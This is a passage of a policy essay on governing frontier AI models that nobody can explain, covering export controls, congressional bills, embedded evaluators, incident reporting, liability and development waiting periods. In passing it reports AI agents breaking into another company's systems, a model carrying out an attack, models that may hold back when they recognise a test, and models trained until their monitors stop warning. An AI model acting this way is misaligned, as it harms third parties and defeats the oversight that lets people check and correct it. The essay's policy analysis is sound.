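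The events that followed looked less voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes them. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

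In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether a participating company could also share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent.

Testing a model's abilities gives officials some of what they would want from an explanation. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, officials learn that it can, without needing to know how it found the weakness. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Officials also can't tell from a model's ability to attack a network when it would attack one without being asked, which was the problem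 in both of the July 2026 incidents.

The government has reasons to keep some test questions secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train for the test. But if the government holds back a model under unpublished standards, the developer is in much the same position as CK. It knows the result and may suspect the reason, but it cannot tell what would have changed the decision. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that, without public rules, an administration could favour a friendly company or punish a critic and nobody could tell. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

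### Who has to prove what

By early December 2026, three serious bills on advanced AI were before Congress or in draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Safety requirement |
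|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards |

When nobody can explain a model, it matters a great deal whether the law requires approval for the model or allows the government to block it, because that determines who has the burden of proof. Suppose the law tolerates a serious failure in at most one use in a million, and a model has passed 3,000 tests without failing. If the developer has to prove that the model meets the limit, the developer will lose, because the tests are consistent with a failure rate a thousand times higher. If the government has to prove that the model exceeds the limit, the government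 will lose, because the same tests are also consistent with a failure rate of zero.

This helps explain the reaction to a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. But if the burden were on developers instead, a regulator that applied the limit above strictly would approve nothing, including safe models.

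A regulator would have to accept weaker evidence than a full explanation, and it would need people to assess that evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an industry blueprint for regulation, points out that a testing requirement is only as strong as the agency behind it, in this case the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. It also suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

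### Evaluators inside companies

A pre-release test examines a finished model for a few weeks. An evaluator who works inside the company can follow the model through training, see how staff use it and read test results that the company would prefer not to publish. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Amodei had earlier committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and writes that the evaluators have now started work. In a similar move, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

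These arrangements replace an explanation of the model with close knowledge of how people built and tested it. They work well against secrecy, because an evaluator would know if a company had skipped a test or had trained a model on its monitor's warnings until the warnings stopped. But an evaluator would understand the model no better than the company's employees do, and might not get full access to it, as METR found at OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face.

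### Records and incident reports

Records are most useful after something has gone wrong. AISI could replay the attack by Mythos 5 because it had the summary the model wrote just before the harmful step. A lender that keeps each application, the output and the exact version of the model can rerun a refused application months later. If the lender has overwritten the model, nobody can check the lender's explanation of the refusal.

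Incident reports also help, because they reveal patterns that no single company would notice, but companies may be slow to volunteer them. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible, so for five days other companies could not learn from OpenAI what to look for.

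*The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* discusses a draft bill that would require smaller developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them and would make them liable for knowingly false statements. Larger developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo an outside audit twice a year. But because the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its models badly discovers and reports fewer incidents, and its record may look better than a careful competitor's.

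Reports also need to include how often people use the system. Five incidents in a million uses is ten times the rate of five in ten million, but without a usage count the reports would look the same. Even with that count, a company may truthfully report only that the cause is unknown. A rule against knowingly false statements applies when a company conceals what it knows, so it doesn't address the explainability problem, which concerns what the company doesn't know.

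The same limit applies to laws that require full disclosure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal that would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Government testers could use that material to run, retrain or search the model, but it would not include an explanation of the model's behavior.

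### Liability for outcomes

Liability law can make developers pay when harm occurs and leave them to work out how to prevent it. How much a court needs to understand about the model depends on the type of liability.

Under negligence law, an injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the first requirement as a formula in 1947. A company fails to take reasonable care if it skips a precaution whose cost *B* is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is how much the precaution would reduce the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a $10 million safety measure would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. *P* × *L* is 0.005 × $5 billion, or $25 million, which is more than the measure's cost, so a company that skipped it would have failed to take reasonable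 care.

With a large trained model, it is possible that nobody knows the precaution would halve the risk. The injured person then struggles to prove that the company was careless. Proving the cause is also difficult, because the person has to show that the accident would not have happened if the company had taken the precaution.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. If it worked as strict liability, Hugging Face could recover its losses by showing that OpenAI's agents broke in, without explaining why they did. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a separate House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers.

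European lawmakers have gone some way towards this while still requiring a defect. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or caused the damage, and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The company can then try to prove otherwise. This shifts the difficulty of proving what an opaque model did from the person it injures to the company that sells it. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but our loan applicant has suffered none of these.

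The effect of liability depends on the developer's ability to respond to it. A company facing a large bill has a strong incentive to make its model safer, but it may not know which change to the training would do so. It might also be unable to pay. If the company in the example were worth only $1 billion, its expected saving from the $10 million precaution would be 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million, so the precaution would look like a bad investment. After a large enough disaster, compensation would also come too late to be much use.

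Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation to it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Companies would be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with safety legislation. Mowshowitz agrees that developers need both, because liability alone does not give them the right incentives. But Amodei's proposal bases liability on fault, and claimants most need an explanation when they have to prove fault.

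### Limiting speed, and the objections

People can also slow development when they don't understand a system. Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a stated level of human oversight. A waiting period gives testers time to find problems while people can still correct them, even if nobody can explain how the model works. But testers may not know where to look, and a fault that appears only in rare conditions could easily go undetected for 90 days.

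Companies object to these rules on several grounds. Dun & Bradstreet argued that explaining its score would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice responded by letting a judge see the secret first. For advanced models, the usual objections are delay and competition with China. Amodei shares part of this worry and rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would shape the rules to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

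Some critics who want stronger rules are also suspicious of the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself. The explainability problem strengthens this objection, because when officials cannot independently check a claim about a model, it matters more whether the person making the claim profits from it.

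In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards with mandatory independent audits. They consider voluntary transparency inadequate because companies decide how much to disclose. That is a good argument for compulsory testing, but it doesn't settle what the standards should contain. Even if a standard requires a low rate of dangerous behaviour, testers may be unable to tell whether a model meets it.

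Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, answers the charge of self-regulation in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She says that "no industry gets to police itself" and describes the bill as a minimum that states could exceed. Hashim and colleagues regard it as the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most other measures would start only after 18 months.

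Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they could push a bill through, though the White House might resist it. If the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of its requirements would take effect in July 2028.
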